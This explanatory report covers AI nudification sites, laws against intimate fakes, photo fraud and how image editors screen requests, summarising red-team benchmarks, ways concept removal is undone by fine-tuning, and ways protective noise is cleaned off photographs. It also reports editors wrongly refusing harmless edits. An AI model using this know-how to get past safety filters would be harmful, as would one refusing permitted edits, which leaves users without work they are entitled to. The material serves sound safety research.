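Other sites publish and sell the finished pictures. On 14 September 2026, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced that it had seized 12 domain names under a court order (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). It alleges that the people under investigation used AI tools to turn photographs and videos of about 1,200 real people into realistic sexual images and videos, then sold them through the sites. The victims were overwhelmingly women and mostly public figures, such as actors, politicians and athletes. The 1,200 are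 people who appear in the material, so this figure is much closer to a count of victims than the Grok estimates are.

*Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026) reports that the investigation began with a complaint from a woman who had found images of herself on a site. Prosecutors had charged nobody when they announced the seizure, and the state law they relied on treats the offence as a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in jail. District Attorney Alvin Bragg acknowledged that many more such sites were still running. Seizing a domain removes a site's address but does not delete its files, and the office is watching for the same sites to return under new names.

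Private individuals are affected too. *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* (Greig, 2026) reports that Bragg told reporters prosecutors knew of domestic violence cases in which partners had threatened to release deepfakes. Such a threat works even if the image is never published, so a count of published images would not include it.

### What the laws prohibit

Laws on intimate fakes intervene at different steps. Some punish publishing the picture, others making it, and the newest are aimed at the tool.

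| Law | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Makes it a crime to publish or threaten to publish intimate images without consent, including realistic fakes; platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours | Signed in May 2025; removal duty since May 2026 |
| US DEFIANCE Act | Would let victims sue people who share such fakes or make them in order to share them, for $150,000 or more | The Senate passed it in January 2026 and sent it to the House |
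| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Makes it a crime in England and Wales to create, or ask for, an intimate fake of an adult without consent | Offence in force since February 2026 |
| EU directive on violence against women | Requires member states to criminalise making and then publishing sexually explicit fakes without consent | Deadline of June 2027 |
| Amendment to the EU AI Act | Prohibits AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Parliament and member states agreed on it in 2026 |
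| Minnesota's nudification ban | Forbids companies to let users nudify pictures of identifiable people | In force on 1 August 2026; an appeals court put it on hold on 2 October |

The British government also announced in December 2025 that it would ban the supply of nudification tools.

US authorities have used the Take It Down Act against websites as well as individuals. On 12 June 2026 federal authorities announced that they had seized CFake.com and SOCFake.com, two domains that published fake nude images of famous women. Prosecutors called it the first domain seizure under the act, according to TechSpot. The Justice Department mentioned thousands of forgeries, while the US Attorney's Office for New Jersey put the number of images and videos in the hundreds of thousands. Italian police had alerted the Americans to the site. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) reports that visitors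 could browse by tags such as "forced" and "degradation".

The Grok case revealed two gaps in the act. The act covers images of exposed intimate parts and sexual acts, so an edit that puts a clothed woman in a bikini generally falls outside it. It punishes publication and threats, so a person who makes a fake and keeps it private commits no offence under the act. Minnesota's legislature tried to close both gaps by regulating the editing tool.

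### Minnesota's ban and the free-speech objection

Under the Minnesota law, to "nudify" is to alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable person did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the part belongs to that person. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages. Only one of the 198 legislators who voted opposed the law.

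xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution. The company had an unlikely ally in the technology blog Techdirt, which condemned both Grok and nudification apps but called the law badly drafted. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) compares it with Minnesota's earlier law against sharing private sexual images. The state's supreme court upheld that law in 2020 under strict scrutiny, the test for laws that restrict speech because of its content. To pass, a law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

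The earlier law passed because it was narrow. It applied only when someone intentionally shared a private image without consent, and it exempted protected uses such as journalism. Masnick and Moody (2026) write in *Nudification stories* that the new law has none of these limits. Its list of intimate parts, taken from the criminal code, also includes the inner thigh. They quote the legal commentator Kathryn Tewson, who points out that if she uploaded a picture of herself in a sundress and asked Grok to change it to a bikini, Grok would break the law by complying. xAI says the ban would also cover pictures of shirtless men, medical illustrations and political parody, all of which are lawful.

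The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replies that the law regulates a product feature, so courts should apply a more lenient test, which requires the state to have a substantial interest and not burden much more speech than necessary. The office also argues that the injury happens when the software makes the image, before anyone shares it. Laws against sharing can be used only after somebody finds the picture, and according to testimony before the legislature, more than half of victims don't know who made the images of them. xAI has told the court that it can switch the feature off selectively.

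On consent, the state answers that an adult who wants a revealing picture of herself can take one. The law also permits a person to make the same image by hand in a program such as Photoshop, if the work takes substantial human skill. The office argues that the law exempts parody because nobody would reasonably believe it.

The reply on consent is the weakest of these, since it accepts that Tewson's edit would be illegal and argues only that she has other ways to get the picture. The brief also confirms that the ban covers a fully clothed person edited into a Speedo. The parody argument fails for satire that looks like a photograph, and current editors tend to produce realistic images. However, a consent exception would be hard to apply inside an editor, because an uploaded photograph doesn't show whether the woman in the sundress is the user, and anyone can tick a box claiming to be her.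 A legislature that adds one therefore has to decide how much checking to require from the company and who is liable when a user lies.

Courts have not yet decided whether Minnesota's AI nudification law violates the First Amendment. Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a temporary order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. The second ruling left the constitutional question open, MLex noted in *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). Frank held that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", the Minnesota Attorney General's Office reported in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He also held that a company facing urgent harm would not have waited almost three months to sue. On 9 September, he declined to suspend the law during xAI's appeal.

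The federal appeals court in St. Louis suspended Minnesota's AI nudification ban on 2 October. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The law had already led to changes in Grok in Minnesota by the time of the September ruling, Ticong (2026) reported in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*.

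### Fraud with edited photographs

Fraud with edited photographs usually targets those who accept a photograph as proof, such as an insurer checking a claim or a bank opening an account. In 2024 the insurer Allianz UK described a claim that used a picture of a tradesman's van taken from social media. Someone had edited the picture to add a crack to the bumper and submitted it with a false repair invoice for more than £1,000. Because the van was real, a claims handler who looked up the number plate would have found nothing wrong.

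Allianz reported that cases involving manipulated images and documents had risen by 300% in a year. The figure includes only cases the company caught, so some of the rise may reflect closer checking. Much of this editing needed only ordinary phone apps, but diffusion editors make such fakes quicker to produce and add matching shadows and reflections that a clumsy forger would miss.

Fraud with fake images can involve very small sums. In December 2025 a customer of the delivery company DoorDash in Austin, Texas, received a photograph of his order at his front door, although nobody had delivered it. The picture appeared to be AI-generated, and DoorDash removed the driver's account. AppZen, which sells software for checking employees' expense claims and so profits from concern about fakes, reported that AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents it found in September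 2025, compared with none the year before.

Forged identity documents carry higher stakes because a criminal can use a single accepted forgery to open an account for moving stolen money. In November 2024 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, warned banks that reports of suspected deepfakes had increased since 2023. Criminals often altered or generated the photographs on identity documents to get past checks on new customers. The reports cover suspected cases, and FinCEN did not calculate total losses from them.

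An image-editing model told to change one digit on a receipt may well alter other parts of the picture, but an insurer can seldom use this to detect the forgery because it has no original for comparison. Small, heavily compressed uploads also hide traces of the edit. The insurer can ask for several photographs from different angles or send someone to inspect the insured vehicle, which gives the forger more to keep consistent.

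### The Vancouver police photographs

An edited photograph can mislead even if the editor had an innocent purpose. In June 2026 the Vancouver police posted pictures of cash and drugs they had seized, and the posts carried a "made with AI" label. After a public backlash, the department said it had used software to remove the names of the accused. But the pictures also showed some $50 notes labelled as $20 notes, as Saleem (2026) reported in *Vancouver Police Just Swapped Their AI-Edited Drug Bust Photos For New Ones*.

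The department's explanation is technically plausible, because an editor that regenerates the whole picture to remove a name can also change the lettering on a banknote or a handwritten total beside it. Saleem instead treats the pictures as an attempt to embellish a modest seizure. The altered notes are consistent with both explanations, and only the original files and the instruction given to the software could show which is correct.

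The police deleted the pictures and published new ones without the label, but some people doubted those too. A missing label could mean that nobody had used AI this time or that somebody had removed it. Covering the names with a black box would have protected the accused just as well without changing the rest of the image.

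## How hosted editors screen and refuse harmful requests

Every request to a hosted editor passes through software controlled by the company that runs it. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a fully dressed colleague and types "put her in a bikini". The company's rules prohibit revealing edits of real people, as X's have for Grok since January 2026. The company can stop the request at several points, with different information available at each.

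OpenAI describes such a sequence of checks in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) notes that the image model it covers is not a diffusion model. However, most of the checks run outside the model, so they can work the same way around a diffusion editor.

### From the typed request to the finished picture

The first check compares the text of the request with the company's policy, using a classifier or language model, before any image generation begins. This catches explicit requests with little compute, but the text alone doesn't show whether "her" refers to a colleague, a child, a figure in a painting or the user herself.

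OpenAI also checks every uploaded image against a database of known child sexual abuse material. If a match is confirmed, it rejects the image, reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and bans the account. Matching finds only images already catalogued, so OpenAI also uses a classifier to detect new material.

Another classifier sorts uploads by whether they show a realistic adult, a realistic child or neither. When OpenAI launched the 2025 model, it allowed no edits to realistic photographs of children, so a wrong label could let through a forbidden edit or block a permitted one. In a test on close to 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the 1,113 realistic pictures of children. One in five of the images it labelled as children showed something else, because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. It would probably label the photograph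 of the colleague in the garden "adult", and nothing else about the photograph is suspicious.

A text prompt and a photograph can each be harmless on their own but together show that someone wants to undress a real woman. OpenAI says that for ChatGPT Images 2.5 it analyzes images and prompts together to look for malicious edits, though this analysis can't establish whether the woman agreed to the edit.

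In ChatGPT, the language model that talks to the user is also trained to decline harmful requests without calling the image generator. It can take the earlier conversation into account, but training doesn't guarantee a refusal, and a reworded request may get a different answer. In tests based on outside experts' attempts to break the safeguards, adding these refusals raised the share of cases without a prohibited image from 95.5% to 97.1%.

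Developers can also train a model to carry out a safer version of the request, such as giving the colleague a summer dress. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes this training for the editor's "thinking" mode, which reasons before it generates.

The last check is on the finished picture, before the user receives it. It can catch a prohibited image however the user worded the request. But an edited picture of a woman in a bikini could look like an ordinary holiday photo, and only comparing it with the original would reveal the violation.

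OpenAI measured the prompt and image checks on requests written to produce prohibited pictures. It let the model generate the images, had an automatic grader pick out the violations, and counted how many each check would have caught:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that violated policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
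| Violations caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violations caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations missed by both, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Thinking mode produced far fewer prohibited images, but the checks caught a smaller share of them, so prohibited images would have reached the user at about the same rate in both modes.

In a similar test of the main Images 2.5 model, 1.09% of the prompts produced a prohibited image that the checks missed. The rate was 0.52% for sexual content and 2.86% for a category covering violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. In the sexual category, the checks blocked 89.1% of the prompts and only 10.4% produced a safe image, so protection there depends heavily on the checks.

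These rates come from a fixed set of prompts, but a determined user can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of success, a user who made 100 attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why companies also monitor accounts. For biological risks, OpenAI combines automated review of conversations with human reviewers and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse. Monitoring can reveal a user who uploads photos of forty different women, but is much less likely to reveal someone who wants one picture of one colleague. Even if it does, the company may act only after that person has the picture.

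### When the harm lies in the image

Companies developed much of their screening for chatbots and text-to-image models, where the request is all text. In editing, whether a request is harmful can also depend on the image. "Change the 3 to an 8" is harmless on a birthday card but may be fraud on an invoice, and "improve the quality" is an ordinary request unless the photograph is a stolen intimate picture.

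Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, measured how far editors rely on the instruction. They took 660 images from eleven risk categories, such as violence, hate and sexual content. Half of the images were unsafe, and the rest were harmless pictures on related themes. They gave each image the same nine instructions: three neutral ones, three that asked the editor to hide or blur sensitive content, and three with harmful intent. The table shows the percentage of requests that each hosted editor blocked:

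| Instruction | Image | Gemini | GPT | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | 86.9 | 81.5 | 2.1 |
| Harmful | Unsafe | 87.3 | 81.7 | 12.3 |
| Neutral | Harmless | 10.6 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Neutral | Unsafe | 24.2 | 22.4 | 12.0 |
| Hide or blur | Harmless | 11.2 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Hide or blur | Unsafe | 20.2 | 20.5 | 11.0 |

When the instruction was harmful, the image made almost no difference to whether Gemini and GPT accepted the request. With a neutral instruction, both editors accepted more than three quarters of the unsafe images. Some of those decisions are defensible, since brightening a violent news photograph adds no new harm. Yang and colleagues recorded only whether the editor accepted the request and did not assess the resulting picture. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT-Image-1-mini, which are older than the systems in OpenAI's 2026 cards.

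These editors screened images well only for sexual content, which shows that screening the image is feasible. Across all nine instructions, GPT accepted 60.4% of requests on harmless images in the sexual category and 14.8% on unsafe ones. In the hate category, it accepted 65.9% on harmless images and 68.1% on unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because nudity classifiers are more mature and hateful or political content depends more on context.

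In *When the Prompt Becomes Visual*, Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026) introduced IESBench, a benchmark of 1,054 images, and found that leading hosted editors often carried out harmful requests conveyed by the image.

Hou and colleagues then tested a defence on the open-weight editor Qwen-Image-Edit, which had complied with every request when they ran it without filters. The defence first asks the editor's built-in vision-language model to assess in words whether the edited image would be safe, appropriate and legal. This adds little time because the model reuses the calculations it has already made for the photograph and instruction. The defence requires neither retraining nor a second model. They argue that such models' safety training works best in language, so putting the request into words makes that training effective.

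The defence reduced harmful compliance from 100% to 66.9% and the average harm score from 4.6 to 3.4 on a scale of 1 to 5. Compliance dropped to 28.3% for copyright tampering but only to 61.5% for evidence tampering, and it stayed at 100% in one category. The defence was weaker against fabricated or misleading information, which a model can often recognise only with current knowledge of the world.

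A smaller test mixed harmful and harmless requests. The model recognised about 75% of the harmful ones when it reasoned in words first, and about half, which is close to guessing, when it didn't. The reasoning clearly matters, but the 75% comes from only a tenth of the harmful images, so the full benchmark, where two thirds of the requests still succeeded, is a better guide to how well the defence protects.

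### Refusing legitimate edits

A company could block more harmful edits by refusing more often, but it would also refuse more legitimate requests. OpenAI's 2025 tests included difficult cases from people trying to break the safeguards. In those cases, the chat model's refusals raised the share without a prohibited image by 1.6 percentage points, but cut the share of permitted requests that the system carried out from 94.1% to 85.6%. On prompts chosen to resemble everyday use, the share of permitted requests carried out fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%, but those prompts contained only text, so they give little information about edits to uploaded photographs.

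Yang and colleagues tested requests to edit uploaded images. Gemini refused 3.6% of harmless edits to 200 ordinary photographs, and GPT refused 0.7%. For harmless pictures with a risky theme, the rates were about 11% and 7%. Both editors also refused about a fifth of requests to hide or blur something in an unsafe image. Such refusals could affect a journalist who wants to obscure a victim's face before publication.

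Wrongful refusals also affect businesses. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a developer complained that the editor was blocking even sleepwear. Another, who was building a virtual try-on tool, reported a similar problem. These reports are anecdotal. Such a tool has to change the clothes in a photograph of a real person, which is also what the user with the garden picture wants.

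*OVERT* (2025), a benchmark for text-to-image models, found wrongful refusals to be widespread. Rewriting the prompt often reduced them but made the image match the original request less closely. OpenAI's two 2026 cards give no rate of wrongful refusals, so they don't show whether low rates of prohibited images required more wrongful refusals.

### Filtering training data and removing concepts

Screening leaves the model able to make prohibited pictures, so developers also try to limit that ability by filtering the training data. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX editors, removes nude and pornographic images and works with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to remove known child abuse material. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes filtering pornographic and violent content from the training data of the model underlying Nano Banana Pro. A model trained on filtered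 data can still combine features from lawful pictures into an unlawful one.

Retraining a large model every time its developer finds a problem would be very expensive. Concept removal instead alters the weights of a finished model so that it no longer produces, say, guns or nudity. An influential method is ESD, which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced. It needs the name of the concept but no additional images. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives its training loss, which in the notation used earlier is:

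‖ε_θ(x_t, c) − (ε_θ*(x_t, ∅) − η · [ε_θ*(x_t, c) − ε_θ*(x_t, ∅)])‖²

Here c is the concept to remove, θ* is a frozen copy of the original model, θ is the copy being trained, and η sets the strength of the removal. The bracketed term is the change that the word "gun" makes to the original model's prediction. Ordinary guidance amplifies this change, whereas ESD trains the model to shift its prediction in the opposite direction.

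Suppose the original network predicts 0.3 with no prompt and 0.5 with "gun". With η = 1, the new target for "gun" is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. At a guidance scale of w = 2, the original model's guided prediction was 0.9. If the prediction without a prompt stays at 0.3, the altered model's guided prediction is 3 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.3, so guidance now pushes the picture away from guns. To remove an artist's style, developers usually retrain only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the network. To remove nudity, they retrain the other layers, so that the removal depends less on particular words.

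In 2023 Gandikota and colleagues wrote that users could not circumvent the removal even with access to the weights. Later evidence contradicts this. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, removed concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then fine-tuned the model on four photographs of a dog, as a hobbyist might do to make pictures of a pet. Two hundred training steps brought some of the guns back. The table shows how often prompts for the removed concept still produced it, before and after the dog training:

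| Removal method | Gun | Nudity |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% → 24% | 44% → 50% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% → 14% | 2% → 30% |
| ResAlign | 4% → 8% | 12% → 14% |
| SHACE | 0% → 6% | 2% → 6% |

Co-Erasing also uses images of the concept when removing it, and ResAlign accounts for later fine-tuning. The nudity figures are high partly because the test counted bare feet, armpits and bellies.

SHACE is Li and colleagues' own method. A model's attention layers contain many parallel units called heads, some of which change little during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues found that later training leaves these stable heads closer to their original behaviour, which could undo a removal stored in them. SHACE therefore freezes the 30 most stable heads and makes the removal elsewhere. When no heads were frozen, guns returned in 34% of prompts after the dog training.

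Li and colleagues' own comparison complicates this explanation, because freezing 30 randomly chosen heads worked just as well on ordinary prompts, with guns in 4% of cases after fine-tuning. The stable heads made a clear difference only against prompts optimised to recover the concept, which succeeded 16% of the time with SHACE and 42% with random heads. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that neither SHACE nor similar methods can guarantee protection against someone who deliberately retrains the model on pictures of the removed concept. These experiments used text-to-image models, and in an editor the uploaded photograph may supply some of the visual information removed from the model.

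### Why screening does not travel with open weights

The filters around a hosted editor are separate programs, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* model card, the download includes filters for prohibited content, and the licence requires users to run them or review images by hand. The company may check known deployers at random, but it can't observe people using the model at home. On its hosted service, Black Forest Labs runs the filters itself on prompts, uploads and finished images.

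Yang and colleagues compared the hosted Qwen editor with the same underlying model running on their own computers. The hosted version blocked a small share of requests, and the local one blocked none of the 5,940. Hou and colleagues tested a defence that a developer could add to a downloadable editor, but the user could remove that too.

The effects of training-data filtering and concept removal remain in a model's weights when others download them. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that safety training before release cut vulnerabilities in its FLUX.2 models by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions. The company commissioned an outside firm, Cinder, to test these and competing models with about 3,800 prompts for intimate or child abuse imagery, including edits of uploaded photographs, and people classified the results. The tests did not measure resistance to fine-tuning.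 The company expects that undoing the safeguards would take more skill, data and computing than with other models, but the dog experiment shows that even retraining for a harmless purpose can weaken concept removal.

Black Forest Labs also acknowledges that it cannot withdraw every copy of a model if someone discovers a flaw after release. If someone opens the colleague's photograph in an unfiltered editor, her remaining technical protection is any safety training the model's weights retain and any protective noise she added to the picture before publishing it.

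## Adding protective noise to a photograph before publishing it

The woman in the garden photograph can alter the file before she posts it, though she can't choose which editor a stranger will use. A protective perturbation is a faint pattern of noise, computed for one picture, that makes an editor return a spoiled result. The photograph should still look the same to a human viewer. Researchers had earlier used such noise against GANs, an older family of image generators. In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to diffusion models with a method called PhotoGuard.

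### Computing the noise

The simpler version of PhotoGuard targets the encoder, which turns the photograph into a latent. It looks for the noise δ that makes the following distance as small as possible:

δ* = argmin ‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖², subject to |δ_i| ≤ 16/255 for every pixel value i

Here x is the photograph with its pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, E is the encoder, and z_target is the latent of an unrelated picture, such as a plain grey one. The limit of 16/255 lets a pixel value of 200 on the usual 0 to 255 scale change to anything from 184 to 216.

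The program starts with no noise and repeats the following steps 200 times. It encodes the picture and measures how far the latent is from the grey one. It works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would reduce that distance, and moves the value two levels in that direction. It then cuts any total change above 16 levels back to 16. This calculation needs the encoder's parameters, so the owner has to run it on an open-weight model.

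Such small changes work because their effects add up. For example, one latent value might depend on the 192 numbers in a colour block of 8 by 8 pixels, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. Changing every number by 16/255 in the right direction shifts the latent value by 0.12. Random noise of the same strength typically shifts it by less than 0.01, because most of the changes cancel out.

The editor then works from a latent that resembles a grey picture, so its output has little to do with the photograph, though it may still follow the prompt. When asked to put two men in a wedding, the editor produced two men in wedding suits, with visible flaws. A second version of PhotoGuard therefore includes the denoising steps in the noise calculation as well, to try to make the final picture grey whatever the prompt. This disrupts edits more but takes so much memory that Salman and colleagues had to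 limit the calculation to a few steps.

Both versions of the noise were tested on 60 edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model used to compute the noise. FID here measures how much edits of protected photographs differ from edits of the originals, so a higher score means stronger protection. Random noise scored 82.6, the encoder version 130.6 and the second version 167.6. The computed noise therefore disrupted editing more than random noise did, but FID doesn't measure how many of the edits became useless to an abuser.

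### Unknown instructions and harmless edits

The owner of a photograph doesn't know what prompt a stranger will use to edit it. *Anti-Diffusion* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) therefore adjusts a text vector until it describes the photograph as well as possible, then computes the noise against that vector instead of a guessed prompt. The noise also pushes the cross-attention weights towards zero, so the editing model fails to match a word such as "coat" to the right part of the picture. The method is also meant to stop people from fine-tuning a model on someone's photographs to generate new ones.

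The method worked much better against fine-tuning than against editing. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on photographs of faces, the generated faces had a similarity score with the real person of 0.66 if the photographs were unprotected and 0.15 if they were protected. For editing, they used 50 pairs of images and prompts and measured how well each result matched its prompt. Protection lowered that score only slightly, from 27.4 to 26.4 with one editing method and from 27.7 to 25.3 with another. In their main experiments, they did not try to remove the noise from the photographs first. *SPIN* (2026), a newer method, deals with unknown instructions differently, by computing the noise over many random variations of the denoising so that it depends less on any one of them.

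Most protections also spoil harmless edits. *TarPro* (Shen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tries to block only the harmful ones. It treats a harmful prompt as a harmless one with an addition, such as "change the background to a desert" plus a request for nudity. Given the full prompt and the protected photograph, the editor should return what the harmless part alone would have produced from the original, in this case a clothed woman in a desert. When the whole prompt is harmless, the noise should not affect the result. A neural network learns to generate noise that meets both conditions, within a tighter limit of 8/255.

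Shen and colleagues tested TarPro on AI-generated portraits with three open editors. An automatic classifier counted how many harmful prompts led to nudity, gore or violence in the output:

| Editor | No protection | PhotoGuard | TarPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 49.3% | 33.6% | 9.9% |
| MagicBrush | 51.4% | 48.0% | 9.5% |
| HQ-Edit | 47.4% | 85.3% | 11.1% |

With HQ-Edit, PhotoGuard made flagged outputs more common. Either distorting an edit does not reliably remove the nudity, or the classifier misjudged the distorted pictures. TarPro did far better, although about one harmful prompt in ten still succeeded. Shen and colleagues also report that TarPro's effect largely survived four cleaning methods. But noise trained to block nudity and gore would probably not stop a deceptive edit, such as placing the woman at a protest she never attended, because that request contains nothing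 TarPro treats as harmful.

### Cleaning a protected photograph

A stranger can weaken the protective noise by processing the photograph before giving it to an editing model. One method is purification, which removes adversarial perturbations. Researchers developed it to defend models, including object detectors, but here it helps the abuser. Even ordinary JPEG compression weakens many protections, because it discards fine detail that people hardly notice, including much of the noise. *DCT-Shield* (2025) notes that stronger noise survives JPEG better but leaves the photograph visibly noisy.

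Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *BlurGuard*, traced the weakness to how the noise is spread between coarse and fine detail. Natural photographs vary little at the finest scale, and earlier protections add a lot of variation there, so the noise is easy to separate from the picture. BlurGuard divides the photograph into regions, such as a face and the wall behind it, and blurs the noise by a different amount in each. It chooses the amounts so that the protected picture keeps roughly the same balance of coarse and fine detail as the original.

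The test used 80 photographs of animals and objects, a noise limit of 16/255 and seven purification methods: JPEG compression, two methods that upscale the picture and four based on diffusion models. For each photograph, Kim and colleagues kept the result of whichever method weakened the protection most. This standard is sensible because a stranger can also try several tools and keep the best result. AdvDM, Mist and SDS in the table are other protections that add bounded noise, and a higher FID again means stronger protection.

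| Protection | Share of FID kept | FID before cleaning | FID after the most damaging cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlurGuard | 93% | 116 | 108 |
| SDS | 48% | 189 | 91 |
| PhotoGuard | 46% | 202 | 92 |
| Mist | 39% | 234 | 91 |
| AdvDM | 38% | 256 | 98 |

Cleaning cost the four earlier methods more than half of their score. BlurGuard kept 93% of its score, but its protection was the weakest of the five before cleaning and only about 10% ahead of AdvDM afterwards. When the noise was limited to 8/255, which makes it harder to see, BlurGuard scored 84.4 and AdvDM 83.3. BlurGuard changes the look of the photograph less. On a scale where 1 means an identical structure, its protected pictures scored 0.93 and PhotoGuard's 0.70.

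In *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (March 2026), Zhao, Zhai and colleagues tested six protections and made the protected images editable again by using a model with a different architecture from the one the protections targeted.

### Protection on hosted editors

Protective noise computed for one model often fails on another, so someone using a hosted editor can get past it just by switching models, without meaning to. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) describes this as a key problem and proposes noise designed to work across different models.

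Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, tested how well protective noise carries over to commercial services. They protected 148 images using an open FLUX.2 Klein model and sent them to GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and Grok Imagine. PhotoGuard prevented a successful edit in 2% to 13% of cases, depending on the version and the service, and BlurGuard did so in 2% to 10%. The noise designed to carry over prevented 7% to 14% of edits.

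Nasery and colleagues then targeted the safety filter around the editor, using wrongful refusals to protect photographs. Their noise makes a photograph resemble sexual material to a group of open image encoders and a safety classifier, in the hope that the company's own filter will make the same mistake and refuse the upload. GPT-Image-2 refused all of the images, Grok Imagine 94% and Nano Banana 2 88.5%. The wording of the instruction hardly matters, because the photograph itself triggers the refusal.

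This protection depends on fairly strong noise. In a test on 48 photographs of people, all three services refused every picture at a noise limit of 16/255, but only 75% to 90% at 8/255 and 17% to 50% at 4/255. At the higher limits, the noise starts to leave visible marks. JPEG compression, resizing and screenshots did not weaken the effect, but a crop typical of social media reduced refusals to between 73% and 77%. An abuser who used open models to counteract the noise could reduce refusals to about 6% to 10%, with some damage to the picture. They could also avoid the company's screening by editing the photograph locally.

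The noise also prevents the owner from editing her own picture on these services, and a social network's filter might flag the picture as sexual when she posts it. Computing the noise takes 15 minutes per picture on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with about half a minute for BlurGuard on a faster one. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) avoids most of this computation by using one pattern for many photographs, though a shared pattern is more likely to be visible.

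### Protecting once against tools that keep changing

The owner adds the noise once, before publication, and can't update the copies that other people save. A stranger can wait for a better editor or cleaning tool, try several and judge the results by eye. The owner must also keep the noise nearly invisible, while the stranger may accept some loss of quality. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a single unprotected copy defeats the protection. That copy may be on a friend's phone or in an old post.

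Hosted services also change. Nasery and colleagues found that their success rate on Grok fluctuated significantly between early and mid-June 2026, possibly, they say, because of unannounced updates. A photograph that passed its owner's test against a service in early June may not still have been protected two weeks later.

Salman and colleagues anticipated the problem in 2023 and proposed that developers train each new model to react to existing protective noise, in effect adding a backdoor for the benefit of photograph owners. They also wrote that governments might have to compel developers to cooperate. In *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) tried a related idea on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They retrained the parts that encode and decode images so that a picture carrying Mist's noise comes out as a high-contrast pattern.

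Anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it to ignore the noise. In the basic version, one pass through a small set of paintings removed the protection. Kang and colleagues then simulated long removal attempts during their own training, and the protection lasted through all 20 passes they tested, a gain they describe as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security". But this change made the model reproduce unprotected pictures less faithfully for every user. Its PSNR, measured against the original model's output, fell from 30.9 to 25.7. The scheme also works only if abusers can't get the unmodified weights, so it can't help with models that developers have already released.

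### Raising the cost for casual abusers

Supporters of protective noise reply that it doesn't have to stop everyone. Salman and colleagues accept that skilled forgers can still fake pictures by hand, but argue that noise can make it harder to do so with a diffusion editor. Some users who asked Grok to undress women on X, for example, might have given up after a refusal.

The argument is weaker for nudification services. Their operators have little reason to refuse sexual material, so noise designed to trigger a refusal would have no effect. An operator could also add a cleaning step once for all customers, without any extra effort from them.

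None of these studies measures whether noise deters casual abusers. They report image quality, refusal rates and the success of cleaning methods, but did not observe people trying to misuse protected photographs. Kang and colleagues come closest to measuring the extra effort, which rose from one training pass to more than 20, but a casual abuser is unlikely to retrain a model. Kang and colleagues also warn that someone who relies on an overstated guarantee is worse off than someone who knows the protection is fragile. The woman might, for example, publish a photograph that she would otherwise have kept private.

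## How diffusion models upscale an image

Unlike an image editor, which changes what a photograph shows, an upscaler is supposed to show the same scene more sharply. The small picture rarely holds enough information for that. Enlarging it fourfold in each dimension turns every pixel into sixteen. If the small picture was made by averaging blocks of sixteen pixels, it records only each block's average, and the upscaler must still supply fifteen values per block in each colour channel.

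### Why a sharp answer has a larger average error

If an image of one black pixel (0) and one white pixel (1) is shrunk to a single grey pixel (0.5), the original is equally likely to have been (0, 1) or (1, 0). A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average, (0.5, 0.5), which is a blur that matches neither possible original. Each pixel is off by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25. A model that picks one of the two sharp pairs at random is exactly right half the time and off by 1 on both pixels the other half, so its mean squared error is 0.5.

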